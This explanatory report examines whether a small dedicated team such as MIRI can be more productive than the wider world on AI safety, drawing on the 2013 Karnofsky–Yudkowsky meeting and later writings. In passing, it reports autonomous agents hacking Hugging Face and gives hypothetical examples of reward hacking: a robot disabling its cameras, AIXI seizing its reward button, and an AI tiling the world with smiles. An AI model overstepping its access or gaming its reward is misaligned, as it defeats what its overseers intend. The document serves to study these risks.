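# Can a small research team be substantially more productive than the rest of the world on AI safety?

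## Where the question comes from and what it asks

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Since at least 2013, people who do or fund this research have disagreed about whether a small, focused team can make more progress than everyone else combined, including universities, AI companies, other nonprofits and governments. The first team they disagreed about was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute.

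The fullest early record of the argument is the transcript of a meeting on 27 October 2013. MIRI lists five participants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow, and Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, worked for the institute. The others were Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, also at Stanford. Karnofsky, who had called the meeting, explained at the start that he, Steinhardt and Amodei kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, but that he didn't really know what the institute was doing or why. MIRI edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript, which Open Philanthropy hosts, before publication, so it is a better guide to what people thought than to their exact words.

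None of the five worked at an AI company at the time. Amodei later joined Google Brain and then OpenAI, where he became vice president of research and worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Expansión's *La paradoja de Dario Amodei* (2026). He left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and five colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which he still runs. The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Karnofsky, who co-founded the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also works at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Yudkowsky stayed with MIRI, Muehlhauser left it for Open Philanthropy in 2015, and Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. The 2013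 argument was mostly about a nonprofit versus academia, but two of MIRI's three critics, Amodei and Karnofsky, now work at a company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

### What MIRI was trying to do

Yudkowsky, when asked what MIRI was for, said that civilization was not handling the problem by itself and that he didn't expect this to change, so MIRI would "just go do it." MIRI planned to gather people who could map the theoretical problems between existing knowledge and a safe design, and to find the money to pay them. In practice that meant running research workshops and writing up open problems clearly enough for outsiders to start on them. Muehlhauser had moved MIRI from strategy research to technical research at the beginning of 2013. He thought no one else would do the technical work, and other groups had by then taken over much of the strategy research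 and community building.

Yudkowsky never had much hope that MIRI could approach an arbitrary AI project thirty years later, on the verge of catastrophe, and make its system safe by handing over papers. He thought the project would have to treat safety as a design requirement from its first day. It did not have to be MIRI's own project, but it would have to be far more worried about safety than any AI project he knew of.

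Late in the conversation, Karnofsky organized the discussion around three questions: whether friendliness has to be built into an AI from the ground up, whether it is worth trying to engage academia, and whether MIRI's research agenda is a good one.

Each bears on how much a small team can do. If safety has to be in the design from the start, the people who solve the problem are more or less the people who build the AI, and a scattered community publishing papers can give them only limited help. Steinhardt instead thought that the more technical safety work researchers have done, the later in development they can add safety.

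Karnofsky asked whether MIRI could get academics interested and whether any good would come of it. This puzzled Muehlhauser, who said he saw engaging academics as a large part of his job. Part of the remaining disagreement was tactical, about whether to engage mathematicians or people who work on AI. The rest was about whether anyone could safely work on the problem in public.

According to Karnofsky, they had not yet discussed the research agenda. They did so toward the end of the meeting, and most of that discussion was a long attempt by Yudkowsky and Steinhardt to agree on how to state the problem of an AI that pursues a goal and still lets people switch it off.

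### AI safety, alignment and Friendly AI

AI safety researchers worry about harms ranging from accidents with present systems to human extinction. *The Problem* argues for the extreme end on the grounds that AI progress will not stop at human ability, and that systems as general as a person would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every capacity, including scientific and military ones. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years at 10 percent. An example from the nearer end occurred in the summer of 2026, when autonomous AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026) counts the hack among a series of incidents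 that left Silicon Valley afraid of losing control of its own tools.

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Training agents not to attempt a break-in is alignment work, while building an enclosure they can't leave, or a monitor that detects when they leave it, is another kind of safety work.

At the meeting, Yudkowsky gave an example of how alignment might fail. Suppose an AI is supposed to make people happy, and at first the only way it can do so is to make them smile. It passes ten thousand tests, then becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and covers the world in smiley faces. The programmers, not the AI, had misunderstood its goal, and no test had revealed their mistake. Amodei and Steinhardt found this implausible because they thought an AI with such a crude goal would have to be very strangely built.

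"Friendly AI" is the older term, which MIRI used until about 2014, for a highly capable AI built to be reliably good for people. Creating one requires building the AI as well as developing a theory of alignment. Yudkowsky expected about 10 percent of the work to go into the rule the system uses to work out what to value, and the other 90 percent into engineering the rest of the AI so carefully that the rule would stay intact as the system rewrote itself. A team that takes on Friendly AI therefore has to do most of the work of building advanced AI, and to a stricter standard than its competitors.

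### Three different claims

"More productive than the rest of the world" can mean at least three things:

- (a) Members of the team produce more useful work per person than researchers elsewhere.
- (b) The team's total useful output is larger than everyone else's total over the same period.
- (c) The team solves the problem before somebody builds dangerous AI.

All three come up in the Open Philanthropy transcript, and the speakers shift between them. When Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky how he compared with academics, he was asking about (a). Yudkowsky fell back on his observation that hardly anyone else was making progress. That is evidence about (b) but little evidence about (a), because even an ordinary group can outproduce a field that produces nothing. Muehlhauser raised (c), calling it a common and quite reasonable objection that a nonprofit could hardly build Friendly AI before the world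 built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability in all areas. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't really think in those terms; he looked at the problem and tried to pull resources toward it.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the claims are. Take a team of 10 people who each produce 5 units of useful work a year, and 500 researchers elsewhere who each produce 1 unit. Per person the team is five times as productive, so (a) holds. In total it produces 50 units a year against 500, so (b) fails, and by a lot. To draw level, each member would have to be worth 50 outsiders, because 50 is the ratio of the headcounts. (This assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much. If they duplicate one another's work, the bigger group loses more to duplication and the bar comes down.)

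Now suppose that the 500 work as hard as before, but only 5 percent of what they produce bears on the real problem. The useful output of the rest of the world is then 25 units a year. The team's 50 is double that, so (b) holds. Suppose also that solving the problem takes 1,500 units and that dangerous AI is 15 years away. The team alone would need 30 years and everyone together would need 20, so (c) fails despite the team's higher output.

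The result here depends mostly on the 5 percent. This report calls that figure the relevant share, meaning the fraction of published safety research that people who hold a given position count as progress on the real problem. Two people can agree about who published what and still disagree completely about (b), because they disagree about what the problem is.

A fourth quantity, the team's counterfactual contribution, is easy to mistake for (b). It is the work that would have been missing, or would have come later, had the team not existed. If all the outside work counts, the other 500 researchers would finish the 1,500 units in three years without the team, so the team saves about three months. If only 5 percent counts, the work takes 60 years without the team and 20 with it, so the team saves 40 years but the work still finishes five years too late. Both estimates somewhat overstate the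 team's contribution, since its ten members would presumably have done something useful elsewhere.

Claim (c) also depends on the deadline, which can move without anyone becoming a better researcher. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted Amodei in September 2026 as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. The deadline can also move closer. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* summarizes a follow-up meeting with Karnofsky in January 2014, where Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worried that work on making AI more capable is easier to divide among many researchers than safety work is. If so, a richer world with more scientists might reach dangerous AI sooner and gain less on safety. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were much less sure of this than of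 their main views about AI.

The wiki page *List of disagreements in AI safety* includes the related question of whether a small group could create AGI at all, or whether that takes a large company. The answers to the two questions can differ, because a team that could never build AGI might still produce most of the useful safety results. But the two questions are nearly the same under the 2013 idea of Friendly AI, in which building the AI is nine-tenths of the work.

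Some arguments for a small team are not about output. Wei Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thought a main reason to keep a Friendly AI team small was to have a group that could stop and abandon a design it could not show to be safe. Someone could accept that argument and still reject (a), (b) and (c).

### What hangs on the answer

The first reason to ask this question is to decide where to give money. Karnofsky's job in 2013 and 2014 was to advise on giving, and at the January meeting he, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed that it mattered a great deal how neglected a risk was, meaning how little other people were already doing about it. Early in 2026, with Anthropic valued at $380 billion, Transformer calculated that its seven founders' pledges to give away 80 percent of their wealth would come to $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient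 Giving had ever donated. The November listing valued the company at about four times as much. Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety, but whoever distributes it will have to choose between backing a few exceptional groups and paying for a whole field. Test (b) is the wrong one for that choice, because a donor needs to know what the next grant would add. A team that produces a tenth of what the rest of the world does could still be the best place for that grant.

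The answer also affects whether a team should publish its results. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser worried that knowledge of how to build a Friendly AI is also knowledge of how to build an AGI, and that somebody would use it for that. A team that keeps its results secret gives up little if outsiders contribute almost nothing useful, but if they do most of the useful work, the team loses most of the help it could get and the outsiders can't use its results.

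Individual researchers face a version of the same choice when they decide whether to join a small independent group, a university, or an AI company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) set out his thinking on safety-minded people at AI companies as he left Open Philanthropy, after nearly seven years, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. A team's large per-person advantage is a reason to join it only if the advantage comes from how the team works, rather than who is already there, and a newcomer would share in it.

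Four answers to the main question recur. In 2013, Yudkowsky held that a few people who chose the problem for its importance, and understood how hard it was, could make the progress that the rest of the world showed no sign of making. Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for any hand-picked team and that work on it had to grow into a large academic field, as string theory did. A third camp holds that access matters more than size, because the most useful safety work needs frontier models, which only a few companies own. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critical account, interprets Anthropic's version of this view as a plan to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. Others think no research effort, small or broad, will finish in time unless governments or the companies themselves slow AI development.

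## The case for a small dedicated team

Most of Yudkowsky's case for a small team concerns the people outside it. The invented team of 10 and the 500 outsiders show why. Suppose a team member does *a* units of useful work in the time an outsider takes to do one unit of any kind, and only a fraction *s* of the outsiders' work (the relevant share) bears on the real problem. The team produces more than the rest of the world when

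10 × *a* > 500 × *s*

If the team members are no better than anyone else, *a* is 1, and the team still comes out ahead as long as *s* is below 2 percent. Yudkowsky argued that *s* was tiny and would stay tiny, and that *a* was large. He also had reasons for wanting a small team that were unrelated to output.

### Neglect

The argument from neglect doesn't assume that the team is unusually talented. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Peter Hurford asked where the estimate in the title came from. Yudkowsky replied that it rested mostly on taking at face value that nobody else seemed to be doing similar work, or to care enough to start. He wrote that one more person makes little difference to a rope that many people are already pulling, but that hardly anyone was pulling this one. He also thought people expected failure because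 the problem was important, which he considered a bad reason. He argued that if it were an ordinary math problem, they would expect money for workshops and researchers to lead to progress.

One commenter replied that a small team might make progress and still fail, since getting 80 percent of the way is worth nothing if someone else finishes a dangerous AI first. That seems right, and the neglect of the problem doesn't resolve the objection, because a problem few people work on may still be too hard for a small team to solve. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to estimate the chance of doing something that looks impossible, but he thought enough of the work probably had to be done in sequence to make an early start worthwhile.

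Someone who judges how neglected a problem is by the work he has noticed will overestimate the neglect. In a transcript that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt said that people would have plenty of incentive to work out how an AI should decide what to value, well before anyone built a superhuman one. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he expected that still to be true in thirty years. Steinhardt then remembered research in which an expert drives a car and a learning system tries to infer which goals would explain the driving. He conceded that this was a toy version of the problem, since the researchers had already told the system what counted as road, but Yudkowsky hadn't heard of it.

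A problem can also stop being neglected. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, pointed out in Hurford's thread that people like Bill Gates and the AI researcher Peter Norvig knew broadly what the risk was but thought it too early to act. They would turn to the problem if they saw AGI coming, and if a small group could solve it in a few decades, a large part of the AI community could probably do so in a fraction of the time. Shulman asked Yudkowsky whether, if it were 1960, he would rather have ten smart people working on Friendly AI until 1980 or a billion dollars and a large movement starting in 1990. Yudkowsky said he'd rather have both. That doesn't answer Shulman's point that ten people working alone on a neglected problem can be too early to do much about it.

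### A rare combination of skills

Yudkowsky also thought that a few people were better at this work than others, which is an argument about *a*. Karnofsky accepted part of it at once. He said that brilliant academics attack a problem well once they have it, but pick their problems somewhat randomly. Choosing problems by importance instead is called cause neutrality, and Karnofsky knew from his work in charity how few people do it. Yudkowsky said that this was one ingredient and that there were about five others like it. He couldn't write them down as exercises, as he had with other reasoning skills, but he described two of them.

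People in computer security are trained to attack their own proposals, inventing an algorithm and then trying to break it. According to Yudkowsky, hardly anyone did this with Friendly AI. His example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent with unlimited computing power. He said people who discussed AIXI didn't point out that it would kill its user and hold down its own reward button. When Yudkowsky started out, he went through about ten theories of his own, found the flaw in each, and arrived at a design that he later called "crap" as well. It worried him that other people didn't even do the first ten rounds.

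The other skill is treating the whole world as one subject, or a "single magisterium." Many scientists are careful in the laboratory but much less careful when they discuss superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky wanted people who would hold claims about Friendly AI to the same standard as any other claim.

None of these skills is exotic, and Yudkowsky agreed that some academics had some of them, but he said the combination was rare. Suppose that one researcher in ten has each of the three skills, and that having one makes the others no more likely. Then one in a thousand has all three, and a field of 500 able people could easily contain nobody who does. This is probably the best explanation of how a few people could be worth more than a whole field without being geniuses, but it depends on the skills being independent. If people who start to take the problem seriously tend to pick up all three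 at once, the combination is only about as rare as such people are, and a field can recruit them.

In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017, Yudkowsky added that money can't easily buy the combination. People with ordinary caution can't recognize someone whose caution goes a level deeper, and they don't know what they are missing. So when a donor or a government starts a new project, by default nobody on it has the right mindset. His advice to anyone who insisted on trying anyway was to look first for an outstanding expert in computer security, not one in machine learning.

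### Why a field of able people might miss the problem

If the rest of the world neglects the problem by accident, *s* will rise as soon as people notice. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting it to stay low is what institutions reward. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) opens with the question of when you should think you might be able to do something unusually well. The answer depends on what the people in a field compete for. Thousands of skilled traders compete to find mispriced stocks, so an amateur shouldn't expect to find one. But if the people in a field compete for something other than what you want, they can be clever and hard-working and still leave it undone.

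The book sorts the causes into three groups, and academic AI research in 2013 arguably suffered from all of them. Sometimes the people who make decisions don't bear the consequences, as when a professor lost nothing by ignoring the long-term risk. Sometimes they can't learn what they need to know, like a hiring committee judging work on a problem that has no agreed standards. And sometimes everyone is stuck in an arrangement that nobody can escape by acting alone. Even if every AI researcher had wanted the field to work on long-term safety, the first to switch would have published less and lost jobs to the others. Researchers in such a field tend to choose questions that yield a paper within a year over ones that may take ten years and yield nothing.

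MIRI felt this pressure too. One of its best-known open problems was the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty in logic about how a system can trust a successor that reasons the same way it does. Steinhardt had assumed MIRI thought a Friendly AI would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky told him that it might never come up, and that its great merit was being crisp enough for other people to work on. He said such problems were extremely hard to find, and he expected to have to do most of the work on a problem himself before outsiders would finish it. Steinhardt agreed that doing so would attract academics, because they could get a paper with little effort. Academics did respond to publishable problems, as the theory predicts, but a small team that wants their help has to choose its problems partly by whether academics could publish work on them.

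The computer scientist Scott Aaronson liked the book and wrote in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that its insights about how bureaucracies fail "are gold." But the theory explains how a field *could* overlook something important, and one can tell that kind of story about any field. Yudkowsky himself warned of this in *Living in an inadequate world*, a chapter of the book, where he describes a sloppy reader who dismisses what physicists say about the Higgs boson because academia is broken. Such a reader will find inadequacy everywhere, whether or not it is there. It is usually better to look for direct signs of failure, such as insiders describing in detail what has gone wrong. Yudkowsky's own direct evidence could also be wrong. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, argued that the book contained a mistake that undermined one of its key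 points.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) makes the claim about institutions much stronger. By then AI safety was a field with funding and staff, so he could no longer say that nobody was trying. He said instead that the field was not making real progress. He thought most of its members worked on problems where they could appear to succeed, that the field couldn't recognize real progress if it happened, and that more money would mostly produce noise. In the inequality, new researchers add to the 500 but lower *s*, so the rest of the world's useful output hardly changes.

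He also didn't think that hiring acclaimed researchers from other fields would help, because they made their names in fields where people soon find out whether a result is right, and they might do much worse where nobody can tell. They wouldn't know where the real difficulties were, and neither would their funders. He granted that very talented young people who were interested and had done the reading had better odds than someone picked at random, but he had little hope for anyone who needed somebody else to point out the dangers first. That is a strange condition, since nobody expects a climate scientist to have discovered global warming unaided.

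A more serious difficulty is that if the field can't recognize progress, a small team needs some way to recognize its own. Yudkowsky's answer is that a few people can recognize progress, which raises the question of how anyone else could check that they are right.

### Keeping results private and being able to stop

A small team might be preferable even if it produced less. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said he would like the idea of a large academic field much better if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without anyone having learned, five years earlier, how to build an AGI. He thought the two required mostly the same knowledge, and that the unsafe version required less of it. In *Six Dimensions*, he guessed that if a careful project's key ideas leaked, someone could use them to build a world-destroying AI with 10 percent of the labor.

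Small groups are better at keeping secrets. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. Ten people would have about a 90 percent chance of keeping it for the year, and five hundred would have less than a 1 percent chance.

But this calculation depends on how many people know the secret, not how many work on the project. In his 2017 document, Yudkowsky therefore calls for closed compartments within a project, staff who have passed something like a government security clearance, and a server room with no outside connection and guards inside. He also calls for enough people and computing power to stay about two years ahead of everyone else. The obvious candidate for that was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had a "great mass of superior people." By then the small team he had in mind looked more like a closed group inside a large company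 than a nonprofit working alone.

Secrecy also conflicts with one of the rare skills. Cryptographers trust an algorithm largely because strangers have tried to break it and failed. Karnofsky made a similar point at the meeting, saying that fields often have the habit of criticism even where individuals lack it, and Yudkowsky agreed that people have an incentive to criticize other people's theories. A team that keeps its designs private has to do all the attacking itself, so no outsider can point out a flaw that all its members miss.

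The other argument for a small team is that it can abandon a design it can't show to be safe. Ten people can agree in advance on what would make them stop, but in a field of 500 researchers, one can carry on after the other 499 have stopped. Yudkowsky wanted the technical leaders of an adequate project to have a way ready to erase the disks if the board suddenly decided to release the AI to the public, and he wanted a board that wouldn't object to this precaution.

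Stopping helps only if the team is ahead, because a team that is behind can't protect anyone from the leading project by stopping. Yudkowsky expected that for at least a year after a powerful system was built, its builders wouldn't be able to use it safely, and anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards and end the world. A team with a two-year lead could spend that year being careful. Both arguments therefore give a good reason to keep a leading project small and closed, but no reason to expect such a project to take the lead.

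### The circularity objection

At the 2013 meeting, Amodei and Karnofsky didn't dispute that cause neutrality was important and rare, but they doubted the other skills. Every example Yudkowsky gave of having those skills, and of other people lacking them, came from Friendly AI. Amodei pointed out that in a developed field he could list fifty really good academics and compare someone with them. Friendly AI had no such list, and part of the argument was about whether it deserved to be a field at all. Steinhardt said more bluntly that Yudkowsky seemed to judge people by how much they agreed with things he considered obvious and settled. Yudkowsky said he could understand how it looked that way from the outside.

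This objection is more serious than it may seem, because *a* and *s* both depend on one person's idea of what the real problem is. In the earlier example, the team led by 50 units to 25 because only 5 percent of the outside work was relevant. If Yudkowsky is wrong about the problem, and half of the outside work is relevant but only a fifth of the team's is, then the team is behind by 10 units to 250. The estimate can be this far off because the same mistake overstates the team's side of the inequality and understates the other.

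Evidence from another field would help, and Amodei asked for it. Yudkowsky mentioned the training of computer security people. Amodei explained that he wanted an example outside Friendly AI where Yudkowsky had the skill and others didn't, but the conversation moved on before Yudkowsky gave one.

Yudkowsky had offered some candidates in Hurford's thread. One was the AI-Box Experiment, a role-play in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting him out. Another was a very popular Harry Potter fan fiction that he used to recruit medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. People probably wouldn't have thought either likely in advance, but they show a gift for persuasion and writing, not for research. Shulman was open to more relevant evidence. He would admit that he had been badly wrong if a jury of AI researchers, blinded as far as possible, found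 that MIRI's workshops produced many times more than comparable researchers did. Yudkowsky thought academics would be terrible judges of anything that didn't come with overwhelming evidence. He may have been right, but rejecting the judges because their standards are wrong brings back the circular reasoning that Amodei complained about.

Yudkowsky's forecasts offer another outside check. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* draws on old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to describe a series of dramatic and confident beliefs about technology. It found that the older ones turned out wrong and the unresolved ones looked overconfident. He also had some successes. He told the meeting that he had once made up an example for a chapter on machine ethics, in which a bank's neural network rejects people with black names even though the bank has forbidden it to use race,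 and something like that later happened. Forecasting and research are different skills, so a bad record doesn't refute him, but it does remove a reason to take his view of the field on trust.

Karnofsky's simpler explanation for the bad proposals was that their authors didn't take Friendly AI seriously and hadn't thought about it for long. He said new fields often begin with people saying stupid things and get much smarter once the subject gains some credibility. His own case supports this. Yudkowsky cited one of Karnofsky's ideas about AI as a proposal whose author had failed to attack it, but then agreed that GiveWell, which Karnofsky ran, was extremely self-critical. So Karnofsky knew how to criticize his own ideas. Either he dropped his usual standards when he thought about AI, as Yudkowsky's point about a single magisterium would predict, or the roughly fifteen hours Amodei guessed he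 had spent on it were not enough.

Steinhardt said that for at least their first hundred hours on the problem, newcomers should be judged by their general skills, not by whether their specific proposals are reasonable. He compared judging them by their proposals to judging Yudkowsky by how well he could implement a machine learning algorithm. The researcher Paul Christiano's case suggests that Steinhardt had a point. In 2013 Christiano was Yudkowsky's first example of someone who had asked the wrong fundamental question. Four years later, in *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody except himself and Christiano was "in the arena of comparison," although he still thought Christiano's scheme far too costly. If someone Yudkowsky later ranked as one of the two best people in the field could make such a poor impression early on, then first proposals are a bad way to find out how rare the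 skill is.

Yudkowsky's main defense was to drop the claim about skill. He said he didn't care whether he had rare or special abilities and didn't know why other people failed to make progress on Friendly AI. He had only observed that they failed, and assumed this would continue. He would believe in other people's ability when he saw it, and he thought Benja Fallenstein, who had been working on the problem for many weeks, might be acquiring it. If the National Security Agency (NSA) turned out to have a secret Friendly AI project far ahead of MIRI, he would conclude that his observation had been wrong, and he had never been confident of it.

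This retreat preserves the argument from neglect, since nobody in the room disputed that people had little intelligent to say about Friendly AI in 2013. But it gives up the argument that *a* is large and leaves the forecast about *s* with little support. Someone who doesn't know why other people fail can't say whether they will keep failing once AI looks close and the money arrives. The theory of institutions in *Inadequate Equilibria* was an attempt to explain why they fail. It works best for universities and their journals, and an AI company that fears its own product has different incentives.

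By 2017 he had gone beyond the modest version. He wrote that giving a new project the right mindset essentially meant trusting either him or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, with Christiano as a possible exception. Discovering a better project at the NSA would have changed his mind in 2013, but on his 2017 view he would first have had to decide whether the people running it understood the problem.

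## The case for a broad research community

Karnofsky wanted a large field because he thought the problem was very hard. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said he probably expected Friendly AI to be harder than Karnofsky did, which surprised Karnofsky, who had assumed the opposite. In MIRI's transcript, Karnofsky calls the problem too hard for Yudkowsky and a "self-crafted team" of people he had trained to solve. He thought it needed a decentralized, diverse community of brilliant academics.

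Karnofsky's model for a broad research community was string theory, a branch of theoretical physics in which very able people have worked for decades on questions with no commercial use. As Karnofsky understood him, Yudkowsky would have loved Friendly AI to become a field like that but thought it was too much to hope for. Karnofsky replied that they would just have to manage it. The comparison is a little awkward, since experiments have yet to confirm string theory. The example shows that a very hard problem can attract a whole field of brilliant people, but not that they will solve it.

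Karnofsky also thought most of the work should wait. He expected better AI to make the problem easier by orders of magnitude, because researchers could then experiment on a real system instead of relying on pure theory. Even then, it might be almost impossibly hard. If he was right, a team gains little from starting decades early, and the number of able people ready when the tools arrive matters more.

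### Getting academics interested

Karnofsky agreed with Yudkowsky that academics lack cause neutrality, but he didn't think they needed it. Someone who would never have picked Friendly AI for its importance might still work on it because a colleague did, or because it had become respectable. Once good people were working on it, he expected them to criticize their own ideas as they do in any other field. Yudkowsky conceded that the other missing skills would "plausibly not" be as big an obstacle at that point. But he said Karnofsky had spent years watching people fail at cause neutrality, and should expect to underrate skills he had less experience with. Karnofsky admitted that neither of them could test his claim.

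Yudkowsky said that much of his strategy came from watching the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, try and fail to engage academics. Amodei thought Foresight had failed because it was wrong. He said that a physical limit on how little heat a computer can give off undercut its worries about tiny, extremely fast computers, and that he wasn't convinced by its ideas for getting around the limit. Yudkowsky thought Foresight was well ahead of Amodei on this. If Amodei was right, the episode is evidence that academics can tell a good argument from a bad one, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky took from it.

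Steinhardt described a more specific plan for recruiting them in a conversation with Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014, which MIRI (2014) summarized. He would start from the harm that badly engineered systems do and point out that people rely on autonomous systems more every year. He wouldn't mention superintelligence, since he thought the problem was really important even though he didn't accept several of MIRI's claims about superintelligence. Then he would show researchers a well-defined "next core difficulty" and, if possible, a way to measure progress on it, because people tend to work on what they can evaluate. He also wanted a continuous range of problems, from those in the systems of the time to those in systems a few decades later, so that nobody had to begin with the hardest one.

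Muehlhauser had already drafted a similar pitch, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs." He said some people weren't excited about it because they thought it would lead researchers to work on barely valuable things.

### The mobilization argument

The point about mobilization that Shulman put to Yudkowsky in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of academics. With its conclusion spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

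1. If a small group could solve the problem over decades, a mobilized AI community could probably do it much faster.
2. The closer AI visibly gets, the more likely the AI community is to mobilize.
3. So if a small group could solve the problem, there is a good chance that the world would solve it without that group.

Shulman was replying to a commenter called Furcas, who thought that humanity was probably doomed but that, if it survived, MIRI had a more than 10 percent, and maybe 50 percent, chance of turning out to have been valuable. Shulman took this to mean that MIRI would have made the difference between survival and extinction. These beliefs don't fit together well, because the easier the problem is for ten people, the easier it should be for everyone else, and if everyone else can't solve it, the ten probably can't either. A small team makes the difference only if the problem is of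 intermediate difficulty, so that the team can solve it with decades to work but thousands of people can't solve it in less time.

He still thought MIRI's existence had reduced the risk of extinction, though by less than 10 percentage points, and that this was well worth paying for. Similarly, a laboratory working on a malaria vaccine can be worth funding even though most such laboratories won't invent one. In the terms used earlier, he thought MIRI's expected counterfactual contribution was small but very valuable.

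### Whether the field would start too late

The step from a small group to a large community assumes that people can divide the work. Serial work, whose steps must follow one another, doesn't go faster with more people. If a problem has *s* years of serial work and *p* person-years of work that people can share out, then *n* people need about

*s* + *p*/*n* years

Suppose two problems would each take a team of 10 researchers 30 years, ignoring any duplicated work. The first has 2 years of serial work and 280 person-years that can be divided among researchers, so a community of 1,000 could finish it in a little over 2 years. The second has 20 years of serial work and only 100 person-years that can be divided, so the same community would need just over 20 years. If the AI community mobilizes ten years before dangerous AI arrives, it would solve the first problem with time to spare but fall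 far short on the second. A team of 10 that started thirty years ahead would solve either.

Yudkowsky believed the real problem was highly serial. Wei Dai gave a reason in the same thread. He thought making a superintelligent AI safe was more like philosophy than engineering, and he worried that Shulman's phrase "AI control problem" would lead people to overestimate how much of the work they could do in parallel or speed up with money. This is the best reply to Shulman, but it depends on the size of *s*, which is very hard to estimate for a problem nobody has solved. Philosophers seem to work slowly, but this may be because few of their questions have answers anyone can check.

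The case for a broad community also depends on how much warning the field would get. Yudkowsky told the 2013 meeting that he would be much more optimistic about civilization if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat bigger than the last, that people could plot on neat charts. He instead expected the problems that mattered to appear only once an AI had improved itself far beyond human ability, when it would be too late to learn from them.

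Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected the opposite. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (Shah, 2020), he said that people will see the problems in advance and solve them, since nobody wants to build an AI that works against them. So the disagreement about mobilizing in time is partly about how suddenly AI will become dangerous.

Another answer from supporters of a broad field was to start building it at once. Karnofsky didn't think this had to wait until everyone agreed that AI was near, and he believed MIRI could do a lot of good by raising the issue's profile among the right academics. Muehlhauser complained to Steinhardt that AI researchers told him AI was 300 years away and then turned out never to have thought about it. Steinhardt didn't think this mattered much for their daily work, because he could point to the next fundamental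 problems and would work on the same ones whether AI was 20 or 100 years away.

### Recruiting the machine learning field

Two and a half years later, Steinhardt and Amodei followed this advice themselves. With Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, they wrote a paper addressed to people who work on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from the poor design of a real AI system. They listed five research problems, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot:

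- **Avoiding side effects.** The robot should not knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Avoiding reward hacking.** If the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it should not switch off its own cameras.
- **Scalable supervision.** The robot has to learn what its owner wants even though the owner can check its work only occasionally.
- **Safe exploration.** It can try out new ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
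- **Distributional shift.** What it learned in an office may be wrong or dangerous on a factory floor.

A graduate student could start on any of these problems without having an opinion about superintelligence. Yet the list covers much of what worried Yudkowsky, whose smiley-face example combined reward hacking with distributional shift. Olah (2016) explained the list's purpose in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, writing that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that it was essential to ground it in real machine learning research.

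Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He also disclosed that four of its six authors were his friends and Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. People who had argued with MIRI for years, or worked with it, had set out to recruit others, and a large funder was ready to pay those who joined. The paper is therefore not evidence that the wider world had discovered the problem by itself. Open Philanthropy agreed with Yudkowsky that the cause was highly neglected and that most AI research wasn't aimed at reducing these risks. It concluded that money could fix the neglect.

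Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside went further in *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a series of posts on how to get useful safety work out of the machine learning field. They argued that the field makes progress on problems it can measure, usually with a benchmark, a shared test on which researchers compete for the best score. They therefore advised anyone who wants the field's help with a vague safety concern to find a way to measure it. They also wanted researchers to spread their efforts over many approaches, since nobody could say in advance which would matter. Yudkowsky complained that academics choose problems they can publish on, and Hendrycks and Woodside accepted this and tried to make publishable work useful.

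### Whether it would work on the right problem

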